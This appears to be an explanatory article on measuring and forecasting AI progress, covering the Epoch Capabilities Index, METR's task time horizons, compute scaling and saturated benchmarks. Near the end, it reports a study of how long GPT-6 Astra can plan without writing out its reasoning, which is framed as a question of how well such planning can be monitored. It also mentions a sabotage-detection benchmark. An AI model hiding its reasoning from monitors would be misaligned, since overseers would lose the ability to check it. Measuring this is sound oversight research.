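Kearns held out one task at a time, fitted each method to the lowest 80% of scores on that task, and predicted the highest 20%. The average squared error on the transformed scale was 1.156 for the structured model, 1.473 for the principal components used in observational scaling laws, and 3.561 for model size alone. Estimated abilities therefore contain useful information that model size does not.

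The structured model's advantage over principal components is much less certain. It did better on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and one task accounts for about 70% of the gap in average error. The thesis gives forecasters a reason to include measurement error and size explicitly, but it is not yet evidence that doing so improves forecasts.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins benchmarks

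For many commercial models, only total benchmark scores are public. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) can use these because it treats each benchmark like a single question in IRT. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, which researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind developed together. The equation is that of the two-parameter model, with θ for the model's ability and z and d for the benchmark's difficulty and slope:

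expected score = 1/(1 + e^(-d(θ - z)))

The slope is low when a benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks, because scores then rise gradually over a wide range of ability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. To raise its score from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 13 more index points on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, and about 35 more on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08.

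Models that took several benchmarks link those benchmarks, so two models can be placed on the same scale even if they have no benchmark in common. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1 and the easier one has a difficulty of 0. An old model took only the easier benchmark and scored 50%, so its ability is 0. A newer model scored 88% on the easier benchmark, which gives it an ability of 2, and 27% on the harder one, which must then have a difficulty of 3. The latest model took only the harder benchmark and scored 73%, so its ability is 4 on the same scale as the old model's.

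The link's accuracy depends on the model that provides it. If the newer model were especially strong in the subject of the harder benchmark and scored 50% on it, the calculated difficulty would fall to 2 and the latest model's ability to 3. Using many connecting models reduces such errors. The original fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs, and left out models with three scores or fewer.

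Epoch AI's *Overview* describes a later version that uses 41 benchmarks and estimates a range of plausible values for each model's ability. Like Truong and colleagues' method, it uses a Beta distribution for scores. A model now needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% give little information about its ability. The scale has no natural unit, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI notes that a model's value can shift slightly when new results are added, even if nobody has retested that model.

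### The assumption of one ability

The index gives each model one number for ability. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number can't fully capture a model's abilities, but they chose it for simplicity. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the index explained 81% of the variation in scores on average. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while Google's Gemini models tended to show the reverse. Models from developers with different priorities can therefore depart from the common scale in predictable ways.

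Difficulty estimates are least certain for the hardest benchmarks. Suppose all the models tested on a new benchmark score about 2%. With a slope of 0.21, the benchmark's difficulty would be about 19 index points above those models' ability, but with a slope of 0.08 it would be about 49 points above. Scores this low barely help distinguish between the two slopes. Ho and colleagues think their fit probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. A forecast based on an overestimate would predict success too late.

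### The latest values and the trend over time

In Epoch AI's data from summer 2026, Claude Fable 5 has the highest value.

| Model | Release | Index | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0 to 157.2 |
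| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

The intervals of the top two models overlap almost entirely, so the data do not show which is more capable. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 came out after these figures.

The index calculation uses neither release dates nor training compute. Plotting the values by release date and extending the line gives a trend over time, not a scaling law. To forecast the index from training compute, an analyst would also need to know how the two are related, and developers often do not publish the compute they used.

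The trend also depends on which models it includes. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best values have risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points for non-reasoning models. Extending the slower trend from Claude 3.5 Sonnet gives about 142 for June 2026, about 20 points below the actual value.

To forecast a benchmark score, the analyst puts the projected ability into the equation. For example, on a benchmark with a difficulty of 170 and a slope of 0.21, a model with an ability of 162.5 should score about 17%. If the best model's ability rises by another 14 points over the next year, the expected score rises to about 80%. With a slope of 0.08, the same increase in ability would raise the score only from 35% to 63%, so the forecast requires a reliable slope as well as a reliable trend.

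## Measuring difficulty by the time a human needs

Human working time measures a task's difficulty in minutes and hours, and researchers can measure it even for tasks that no model has completed. The Epoch Capabilities Index, by contrast, has no natural unit and can place a hard benchmark reliably only once some models have begun to solve it. METR uses human working times to estimate each model's time horizon, the length of task on which it should succeed half the time, and tracks how horizons grow from one model to the next.

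### Timing the tasks

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, combined 170 tasks from three sources.

| Source | Tasks | Human time | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA (software atomic actions) | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Pick the file most likely to contain a password |
| HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation (9 minutes) |
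| RE-Bench (machine-learning research engineering) | 7 | 8 hours | Write fast code for a graphics processor |

METR wrote the SWAA tasks so that it could measure old models. GPT-3 solved nothing in HCAST, but it solved 65% of SWAA.

Contractors who worked in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity attempted the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. They had about five years of relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. On HCAST, METR paid bonuses for success and for finishing faster than others. METR's own staff did the SWAA tasks, using a web app that could time answers of a second or two. In all, Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours.

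A task's length is the geometric mean of the times people took in successful attempts. If two people finish in one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. Kwa and colleagues found that the geometric mean predicts model performance better than the ordinary average. For 21 HCAST tasks, about an eighth of the suite, researchers estimated the time instead. They also set the length of every RE-Bench task at eight hours, because contractors had that long to get the best score they could.

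Counting only successes makes long tasks look shorter than they are. If half of the contractors finish a task in two hours and the other half would need ten but give up, the recorded length is two hours. This matters because only 286 of the 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench succeeded. Kwa and colleagues defend the choice by arguing that many failures had causes that don't apply to models, such as boredom or a pay scheme that rewarded giving up early. They accept that they probably underestimate the lengths of the longest tasks, which would make models look weaker than they are.

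For short tasks, part of the measured time has little to do with difficulty. In recordings of tasks that took 5 to 15 minutes, contractors often spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

### From repeated runs to a time horizon

Each model works inside a scaffold, software that lets it run commands and see the results. In the original study, each model attempted every task about eight times. METR now uses six runs per task, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page it keeps up to date. Every run counts as a success or a failure. If a task has a continuous score, a run succeeds when it reaches a pass mark that represents human performance.

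Some tasks are close variants of one another, such as building crosswords of different sizes, and a model that solves one will probably solve the others. METR therefore gives each task in a family of n a weight of 1/√n, so a family of nine counts as much as three unrelated tasks.

The last step fits a logistic curve to each model's results:

p = σ(β(log h - log t))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the task's human time, h is the model's time horizon, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(-x)). When t equals h, p is 50%. The formula resembles the two-parameter model of item response theory, with log h as ability and log t as difficulty. But METR fixes the difficulties in advance from human times, so one model's horizon does not depend on how other models did, and the slope β belongs to the model rather than the task.

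To find the 80% horizon, set the odds of success to 4 to 1. With natural logarithms the odds equal (h/t)^β, so:

80% horizon = h·(1/4)^(1/β)

With h = 12 hours and β = 0.6, this gives about 1.2 hours, so a model that succeeds half the time on 12-hour tasks would succeed 80% of the time on tasks a tenth as long.

The slope depends on the base of the logarithm. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports an average slope of roughly 0.6 on the original tasks. It equates a slope of 0.25 with odds that change by a factor of 1.28 when task length doubles, which is true only with base-2 logarithms. Converted to natural logarithms, METR's average slope is about 0.87, which raises the 80% horizon in the example to 2.4 hours, a fifth of the 50% horizon. This agrees with the finding by Kwa and colleagues that 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

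Because each model has its own slope, the choice of success rate can change which model is ahead. With natural logarithms, a model with a 50% horizon of four hours and a slope of 0.5 has an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, while a model with a 50% horizon of two hours and a slope of 1 has an 80% horizon of 30 minutes. If the slope is very low, human time is a poor predictor of a model's chances. When METR applied the method to other benchmarks, it left out those where most models had a slope below 0.25.

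### What a two-hour horizon means

A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks a model can do, not how long it can work alone. Models typically finish the tasks they solve several times faster than people do. A long list of small jobs also doesn't count as a long task. METR treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up.

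A two-hour horizon also does not mean that the model has an even chance on each two-hour task. METR cites a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon is therefore a poor guide to whether repeated attempts at a given task will help.

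The human in the definition is skilled but new to the project, like a freelancer or a recent hire. Kwa and colleagues tested how much this matters on real problems from one of METR's code repositories. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, so two hours of a contractor's work could take a maintainer only 7 to 24 minutes. The models' success rates fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. One problem took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 93, and no model solved it in about 30 attempts.

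Finally, the horizon applies to the kind of work in the suite, which is mostly software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. Even within the suite, a task's length doesn't fully capture its difficulty. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or an environment that changes by itself. Each additional kind lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points relative to what the task's length predicted.

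### The 2025 trend

METR fits each model's curve without using release dates. It then plots the logarithm of each horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line to find the trend.

In the original study, horizons ran from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025. They doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days). The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days, so the choice of success rate changed the length of the horizons but had little effect on how fast they grew.

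Kwa and colleagues trust this slope more than any single horizon. Tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty for models, and a suite that happens to contain easy ones will raise every model's horizon together. Such an error also changes a forecast less than an error in the slope does. Starting from o1's horizon of 39 minutes and a doubling time of 218 days, models would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) in about 4.8 years. If all the horizons were really half as long, that date would be 0.6 years later, whereas if the doubling time were really twice as long, it would be 4.8 years later.

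An error that grows or shrinks with task length is more serious because it changes the slope of the trend. The time estimates for SWE-bench Verified probably contain one. Annotators placed some repairs in the band under 15 minutes, which METR converted to 3.9 minutes, but contractors averaged 33 minutes on four of them. On two repairs in the band from one to four hours, the contractors' times agreed with the annotators' estimates. Underestimating only the easy tasks' times lowers the horizons of weak models and steepens the trend. Horizons on SWE-bench Verified doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. Six timings are too few to prove that this error caused the faster doubling, but they show how sensitive a doubling time can be to estimates of human time.

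### The January 2026 revision

By the end of 2025 the best models could do most of the original tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. It also moved the tests to Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, which changed the results only slightly.

| | Original suite | January 2026 suite |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
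| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Of these, timed with humans | 6 | 5 |
| Horizon of GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| Horizon of GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| Horizon of GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |
| Doubling time since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
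| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The older models' horizons fell and the newer models' rose, which made the trend line steeper. Over the about 29 months from the first GPT-4 to GPT-5, the horizon doubled 4.7 times by the old figures and 5.9 times by the new ones. The models were the same in both sets of figures, and METR thinks the trend changed because the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

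The unchanged figure for the whole period is only limited reassurance, because METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. The new line still uses their old horizons, so much of its length is based on measurements that the revision did not change.

Adding long tasks made the top of the scale more precise. The upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But that interval comes from resampling tasks and runs, and it does not account for errors in the human times, which are themselves estimates for 26 of the 31 longest tasks. If researchers consistently overestimated those times, the strongest models would appear to have longer horizons than they do, and recent progress would look faster than it was. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

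### Why longer tasks are harder

The logistic curve describes how success falls with task length but offers no reason for it. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple one. Suppose a model has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute of human work that a task contains. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive substance:

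p = 2^(-t/h)

If a model's failure rate is constant throughout a task, its time horizon h is a half-life. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so a model with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. The 80% horizon is h·ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32h. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data Ord used, the measured 80% horizon was about 0.25h, which he considered close enough given the noise.

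On this reading, a long task is harder only because it has more steps at which the model can fail, as when disks are added to the Tower of Hanoi. Models then improve by making fewer mistakes per step, and halving the failure rate per step doubles the horizon at every success rate. That would explain why the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at the same pace. It would also mean that models rarely recover from their mistakes.

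Ord compared the curves by eye and judged that his fitted about as well as METR's, with one free number per model instead of two. In February 2026, however, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, abandoned the constant rate. Another researcher had fitted a Weibull curve to METR's data:

p = 2^(-(t/h)^k)

When k = 1, this is Ord's original formula. When k is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on, so a model that gets through the first hour is less likely to fail in the second. Every model's k was significantly below 1, typically near 0.6. The value hardly changed as models improved, even though their overall failure rates fell.

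The table compares the three curves for a model with a 12-hour horizon, using METR's average slope for the logistic curve and k = 0.6 for the Weibull.

| Success rate | Task length, constant failure rate | Task length, logistic | Task length, Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10 minutes | 3.6 minutes | 37 seconds |
| 90% | 1.8 hours | 57 minutes | 31 minutes |
| 80% | 3.9 hours | 2.4 hours | 1.8 hours |
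| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 20% | 28 hours | 60 hours | 49 hours |

The logistic and Weibull curves fit METR's data about equally well, with the logistic slightly ahead, but they give very different estimates at high reliability. Ord reports that the 99% horizon is one-twentieth as long under the Weibull fit as under the logistic fit, an even wider gap than in the table. Determining which curve is more accurate there would take many more very short tasks, which are hard to design and to time. A forecast of when models will do day-long work with 99% reliability therefore depends mostly on which curve the forecaster chooses, and there is not enough data to justify that choice.

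A falling failure rate has more than one possible explanation. The model may recover from errors, or the early steps may determine whether it has understood the task. The fall may also come from averaging over different tasks, as Ord had already pointed out in 2025. Suppose a model has a half-life of 1 hour on half of all tasks and 16 hours on the other half. Its average success rate at four hours is 45%. A single constant failure rate would then predict 20% at eight hours, but the true average is 36%, because nearly all the remaining successes come from the easier tasks. The failure rate seems to fall even though it is constant within every task.

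METR's GPT-5 figures support this last explanation, at least in part. If every task had the same constant failure rate per minute, a model with GPT-5's horizon would have less than a 7% chance of passing all six runs on any task of 90 minutes or more. But GPT-5 passed every run on about a third of them. Tasks of equal length must therefore differ greatly in difficulty for the model. The logistic curve also allows for this, since it treats length as a rough indicator of the ability a task requires.

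People show the same pattern more strongly. In METR's data, their success rate was about 50% on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant failure rate would predict about 0.4% on 12-hour tasks, but people still succeeded on more than 20%, and the Weibull fit gives them a k of about 0.37. This may be because people are better at correcting their own errors. But the human curve also combines people of different skill, which would slow the decline even if they were no better at correcting errors.

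### Time horizon and training compute

Replacing release date with training compute would turn METR's trend into a scaling law. The forum post *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* tried this by matching METR's horizons with Epoch AI's compute estimates. Across the models with both figures, ten times the compute was associated with a horizon about five times as long. The fit was loose (R² = 0.73), and release date predicted the horizon better than compute did. One reason is that methods improved over the same years. For example, Qwen2 72B used about as much compute as GPT-3.5 but had a much longer horizon. The factor of five therefore reflects both more compute and better software. Compute estimates were also missing for o1, o3 and other important models.

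Comparing models of different sizes within one family removes most of that problem, since the developer trained them all in much the same way. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, did this for Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They found a power law:

log h = constant + 0.454·log C

Ten times the compute multiplied the horizon by about 2.8, compared with five in the mixed sample. Fitting a single slope to both families gave an R² of 0.906 over about four orders of magnitude of compute. The horizons levelled off somewhat for the largest models, perhaps because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, which left the larger models with less text per parameter. Correcting for this raised R² to 0.949, but a curve that flattens with scale still fitted better.

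This result is the closest thing to a scaling law for time horizons, but the evidence is thin, and Whitfill and colleagues do not consider it decisive. The evidence covers two model families, and they inferred most of the horizons from scores on other benchmarks. They measured Llama on METR's tasks, but less carefully than METR usually does.

The slope still gives an idea of how much compute contributes to the trend. If training compute grows fourfold a year, a slope of 0.454 makes the horizon double about every 13 months, roughly half as fast as METR's original trend. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that, to account for the rest, better methods would have to make each unit of compute about 3.5 times as effective every year. The 95% interval runs from about 2 to 37 times, so the data separate the effects of compute and methods poorly.

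They also argue that better methods depend on compute, because researchers need it for experiments. If so, halving the growth of compute would halve the growth of the horizon. Using OpenAI's projections of its own spending, in which growth slows after about 2028, they forecast a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033, compared with 2029 if the current trend continues. At 80% success, the delay is seven years.

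That forecast assumes that compute, not research labour, limits the discovery of better methods. It therefore excludes the possibility that AI systems speed up research enough to make up for slower growth in compute. The family comparison cannot test this assumption because it holds methods fixed. The comparison does give a reason to doubt that METR's line will continue unchanged if compute growth slows, a risk that a plot against release dates cannot show.

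## What happens when models reach the hardest tasks

Measuring a model's time horizon requires some tasks that the model fails. By early 2026 the best models failed so few of METR's tasks that their horizons had become hard to measure. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) described the suite as nearly saturated. The suite had 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take a person more than 8 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. Its horizon was estimated at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

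No task in the suite takes longer than 30 hours, so the top of that interval is more than twice as long as any task METR had tested. For a later Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives only a lower bound of 16 hours, which is about as far as the suite can measure.

### Why estimates loosen at the top

If a model still succeeds more than half the time on the longest tasks, the 50% point of its fitted curve lies beyond the data and depends on how steeply the curve is falling at those tasks. The table shows this with invented success rates at two task lengths. Each horizon is the 50% point of the logistic curve that passes through both rates.

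| Success on 4-hour tasks | Success on 8-hour tasks | Estimated 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 40% | 5.0 hours |
| 55% | 45% | 5.7 hours |
| 55% | 50% | 8 hours |
| 80% | 65% | 14 hours |
| 80% | 70% | 24 hours |
| 80% | 75% | 113 hours |

A change of ten percentage points in success rate on the 8-hour tasks moves the weaker model's horizon from 5 to 8 hours and the stronger model's from 14 to 113 hours. If the suite had 20 tasks of each length, ten points would be two tasks.

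The errors are also larger upward than downward, because making the curve slightly flatter moves the point where it crosses 50% much further than making it slightly steeper does. This is why the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from a little under half the estimate to more than five times the estimate. Running the same tasks more times would narrow the interval only a little, because the main source of uncertainty is which tasks happen to be in the suite.

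### What moves the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6

In March 2026 METR published an analysis of how much its results depend on the way it fits the curve, prompted by a mistake in its fitting procedure. The procedure had penalized steep slopes, a form of regularization, which made every model's curve slightly too flat. METR corrected this on 3 March, and the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%.

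A flatter curve lengthens the horizon of a strong model and shortens that of a weak one. Suppose a strong model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks. With a slope of 0.87, its success rate falls to 50% at 4.9 hours, which is its horizon. With a slope of 0.7, the success rate falls more slowly as tasks get longer, and the horizon is 7.2 hours. For a weak model that succeeds on 20% of one-hour tasks, the same change shortens the horizon from 12 minutes to 8. The mistake therefore exaggerated the difference between old and new models.

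Models occasionally fail very short tasks that should be trivial, and these failures have a surprisingly large effect on the fitted curve for the longest tasks. A steep logistic curve predicts almost certain success on a task of a few seconds, and the fitting procedure penalises confident errors heavily. The penalty for a failure is three times as large when the curve gave success a 99.9% chance as when it gave 90%. These failures therefore make the fitted curve flatter, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length.

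METR demonstrated this by changing the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours. Only Claude Opus 4.6 showed a large drop in its 50% horizon, probably because it was closest to the end of the suite.

METR tried about a dozen other ways of relating success to task length. One capped the chance of success at 99.5%, on the reasoning that people fail even trivial tasks once in every 100 or 200 attempts. Others used curves with thicker tails or averaged the results on tasks of similar length. Across these methods, the 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of 2. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised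 the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

METR compared these methods by leaving out one family of tasks at a time, fitting each curve to the rest and predicting the results on the missing family. A logistic curve with one slope shared by all models gave the best predictions. Giving each model its own slope fits the known results more closely, but with so few tasks, much of the variation between slopes is noise.

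A shared slope makes the 80% horizon a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon, so the 80% figure adds no information about a particular model. Models also rank in the same order at every success rate. The usual fit allows models to differ in reliability but measures those differences badly. METR (2026) noted in January that better results on very long tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon, because the extra successes flatten the whole curve.

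*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) separates a task's difficulty for models from the time it takes humans. None of the March fits, which used the same 228 tasks, did this.

About 15% of the suite's tasks are public, including all five RE-Bench tasks in machine-learning research. A developer could have trained on these public tasks, deliberately or not. Leaving them out changed most models' 50% horizons by 5 to 10%, but cut Claude Opus 4.6's from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

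Almost all of this drop came from RE-Bench. On four RE-Bench tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had succeeded in 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% of its runs. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in every run on three of them and in 86% of runs on the other. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised them. The model is also unusually good at optimisation problems in general, which are what RE-Bench consists of. The gain is therefore probably real, but a handful of tasks of one type accounted for nearly five hours of the horizon.

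To estimate the errors in the human times, METR compared different people's times on the same task, and compared researchers' estimates with times people later recorded. It concluded that 80% of individual human times fall within a factor of about 3 of the task's true length, and 80% of estimates fall within a factor of 4.

Such errors in recorded times bias the horizon even if they are as often too high as too low. The tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately those whose times are too high, so a strong model gets credit for solving longer tasks than it did. Some tasks with short recorded times actually take longer, and failures on them lower the 80% horizon.

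METR estimated the size of this bias in two ways. First, it capped every recorded time at 8 hours, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by 10 to 15%. Some horizons stayed above 8 hours, which suggests that a few greatly overestimated task lengths don't explain the long horizons. Second, it used a method called SIMEX (simulate and extrapolate). It added more random error to the human times, measured how much the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to estimate the horizon with no error. For Claude Opus 4.6, the result was 7 hours 38 minutes, 36% below the standard figure.

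The SIMEX estimate is an extrapolation. When METR added as much noise as the data probably already contain, the horizon increased by between 0 and 150%. METR could not rule out any true correction between 0 and 60%.

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard fit after the March correction | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as solved | about 9 hours |
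| One slope shared by all models | about 8 hours 20 minutes |
| Human times corrected for noise | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, corrected for noise | 5 hours 20 minutes |

All of these figures fall within the confidence interval, though the last only barely does, and all are below the standard estimate. But the interval extends much further above the estimate than below it, so someone who saw only the interval would have little reason to expect that most reasonable changes of method would lower the estimate.

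METR's task lengths leave out failed human attempts, which has the opposite effect. METR listed this problem in March but did not correct for it.

### Why the doubling time is firmer than the horizon

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 29 November 2026) addressed that problem. METR's standard analysis treats each task's human time as exact. The reanalysis accounted for three kinds of uncertainty when estimating the horizons and the trend: failed human attempts, times based on only a few people, and tasks that nobody had completed. Including the failed attempts lengthened horizons by 28 to 47%, roughly enough to offset the noise correction in METR's March analysis.

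The uncertainty in human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by only 14%, in a calculation that lets errors on different tasks partly cancel out. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3, so a reported horizon of 12 hours could be about 5 hours or about 28. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

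The doubling time depends on the ratio between later and earlier horizons, so an error that multiplies all of them by 2.3 doesn't change it. On a logarithmic scale, the error shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope.

Even an error that affects only the newest model has a limited effect on a long trend. The first GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes on the January suite, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours about 35 months later. That is about 7.7 doublings, or one every 4.6 months. If the true figure for Claude Opus 4.6 is 7 hours 38 minutes, there were 7.0 doublings, or one every 5.0 months. Reducing the horizon by 36% therefore lengthens the doubling time by only 9%.

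ErnestScribbler suggests that stronger people may have done the harder tasks, and asks METR for the data to test this. The resulting error could grow with task length and so change the slope. Suppose the people who did the one-hour tasks were typical of METR's contractors, while those who did the 16-hour tasks worked twice as fast. A typical contractor would then need 32 hours for the long tasks. Progress from the one-hour tasks to the 16-hour tasks would therefore be five doublings instead of four, and a measured doubling time of 131 days should be 105. If weaker people had done the harder tasks, the corrected doubling time would be longer than the measured one.

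The 10% figure also covers only errors in the human times, not changes to the tasks. When METR changed the tasks in January, the doubling time since 2023 fell by about 20%, from 165 to 131 days. A reliable slope estimate helps with forecasting only if the trend is a straight line. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four differently shaped trends to the January suite. All four fit past progress about equally well, but their forecasts differed greatly.

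### Inventing tasks that a model would fail

When a suite has run out of hard tasks, researchers can add hypothetical ones. In September 2026, researchers tested the limits of this approach by estimating how long a task OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can do without writing out its reasoning. Models usually write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and people or other models can monitor it. Unwritten planning would be harder to oversee.

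The researchers had 37 benchmarks with known human times and based their main estimate on the 31 that require only a very short answer. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the 37, while the earlier GPT-5.5 did so on four. A logistic curve fitted to the 31 gave a 50% horizon of 2.5 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 13 minutes to far beyond the longest task. The researchers then added ten imaginary benchmarks with human times from 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them.

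| Data behind the fit | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 31 real benchmarks | 2.5 hours | 13 minutes to no useful upper limit |
| The same, plus 10 invented benchmarks | 19 minutes | 8 minutes to 1 hour |
| Real benchmarks, without the saturated ones | 9 minutes | not given |

The invented failures made the curve about twice as steep. They also raised Astra's 80% horizon from 60 seconds to about 90, even though they added to its failures. METR's experiment with short tasks had the opposite result: extra successes lowered the 50% horizon. In both cases, results at one end of the scale changed the estimate at the other because only two parameters describe the whole curve.

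The researchers defended the assumption by pointing out that Astra already did badly on some short puzzles, solving 15% of KenKen number puzzles and 31% of sudokus. Harder versions would presumably have brought its score to zero. When the researchers varied the number and length of the invented benchmarks, the median estimate ranged from 13 minutes (20 benchmarks starting at one hour) to 1.6 hours (a single benchmark of 32 hours). Their best guess was 15 to 40 minutes.

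A critic replied that the data did not rule out a success rate of about 60% on new tasks of two to four hours, and that Astra's success did not follow an S-shaped curve. The separate benchmarks support this. Among those that gave a usable estimate, Astra's horizon ranged from 15 seconds on KenKen to 2.6 hours on a test of spotting sabotage from an AI agent's actions. A single horizon for all of them depends heavily on the mix of benchmarks, real or invented.

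The narrow interval of 8 minutes to 1 hour therefore mostly reflects the assumption of total failure. With one invented benchmark instead of ten, the upper limit was 219 hours. The lower limit stayed between about 6 and 13 minutes in every version. A saturated suite can support a claim that a model's horizon is at least a certain length, provided the curve fairly describes the model's results, but an upper limit requires actual results on harder tasks.

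Comparing Astra with GPT-5.5 does not require a curve. Astra did at least as well on 33 of the 37 benchmarks, and its average score was 19.5 percentage points higher. These results are good evidence of a large improvement, but they cannot be converted into a doubling time, especially because GPT-5.5's interval ran from under a minute to about an hour.

### Longer tasks and tasks that need judgment

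METR's update of 20 November 2026 added real tasks at the top of the difficulty range. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, combined new time-horizon estimates with a capability index called MCI and robustness checks. The new suite includes tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, as well as more open-ended work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

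*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of such tasks doubles roughly every 3.6 months (110 days). On METR's January suite, the doubling time was 131 days for the trend since 2023 and 89 days for the trend since 2024. The new figure lies between the two, so it doesn't suggest a slowdown.

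Adding longer tasks extends the scale, but it again raises the problem of measuring how long people take. Few people will spend a week on a test task, and METR estimated some of the new lengths instead of timing them all. Suppose that researchers judge short tasks correctly but estimate week-long tasks at twice their true length. A trend of nine apparent doublings then contains only eight real ones, so a measured doubling time of 3.6 months should be 4.05 months. Over a recent stretch of three apparent doublings, the correct figure would be 5.4 months. Errors in the lengths of the longest tasks therefore most distort the short, recent trends that forecasters check for signs of acceleration.

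It is also unclear whether human time still measures difficulty well for very long tasks. Cotra argues that one person has to keep a one-hour debugging job in their head, whereas a team can usually split up a project of several months. If large projects are mostly collections of tasks that take a week or two, a model that reliably does 80-hour tasks might handle projects of almost any size. Progressing from 80-hour to 800-hour tasks would then require much less new ability than progressing from 8-hour to 80-hour tasks.

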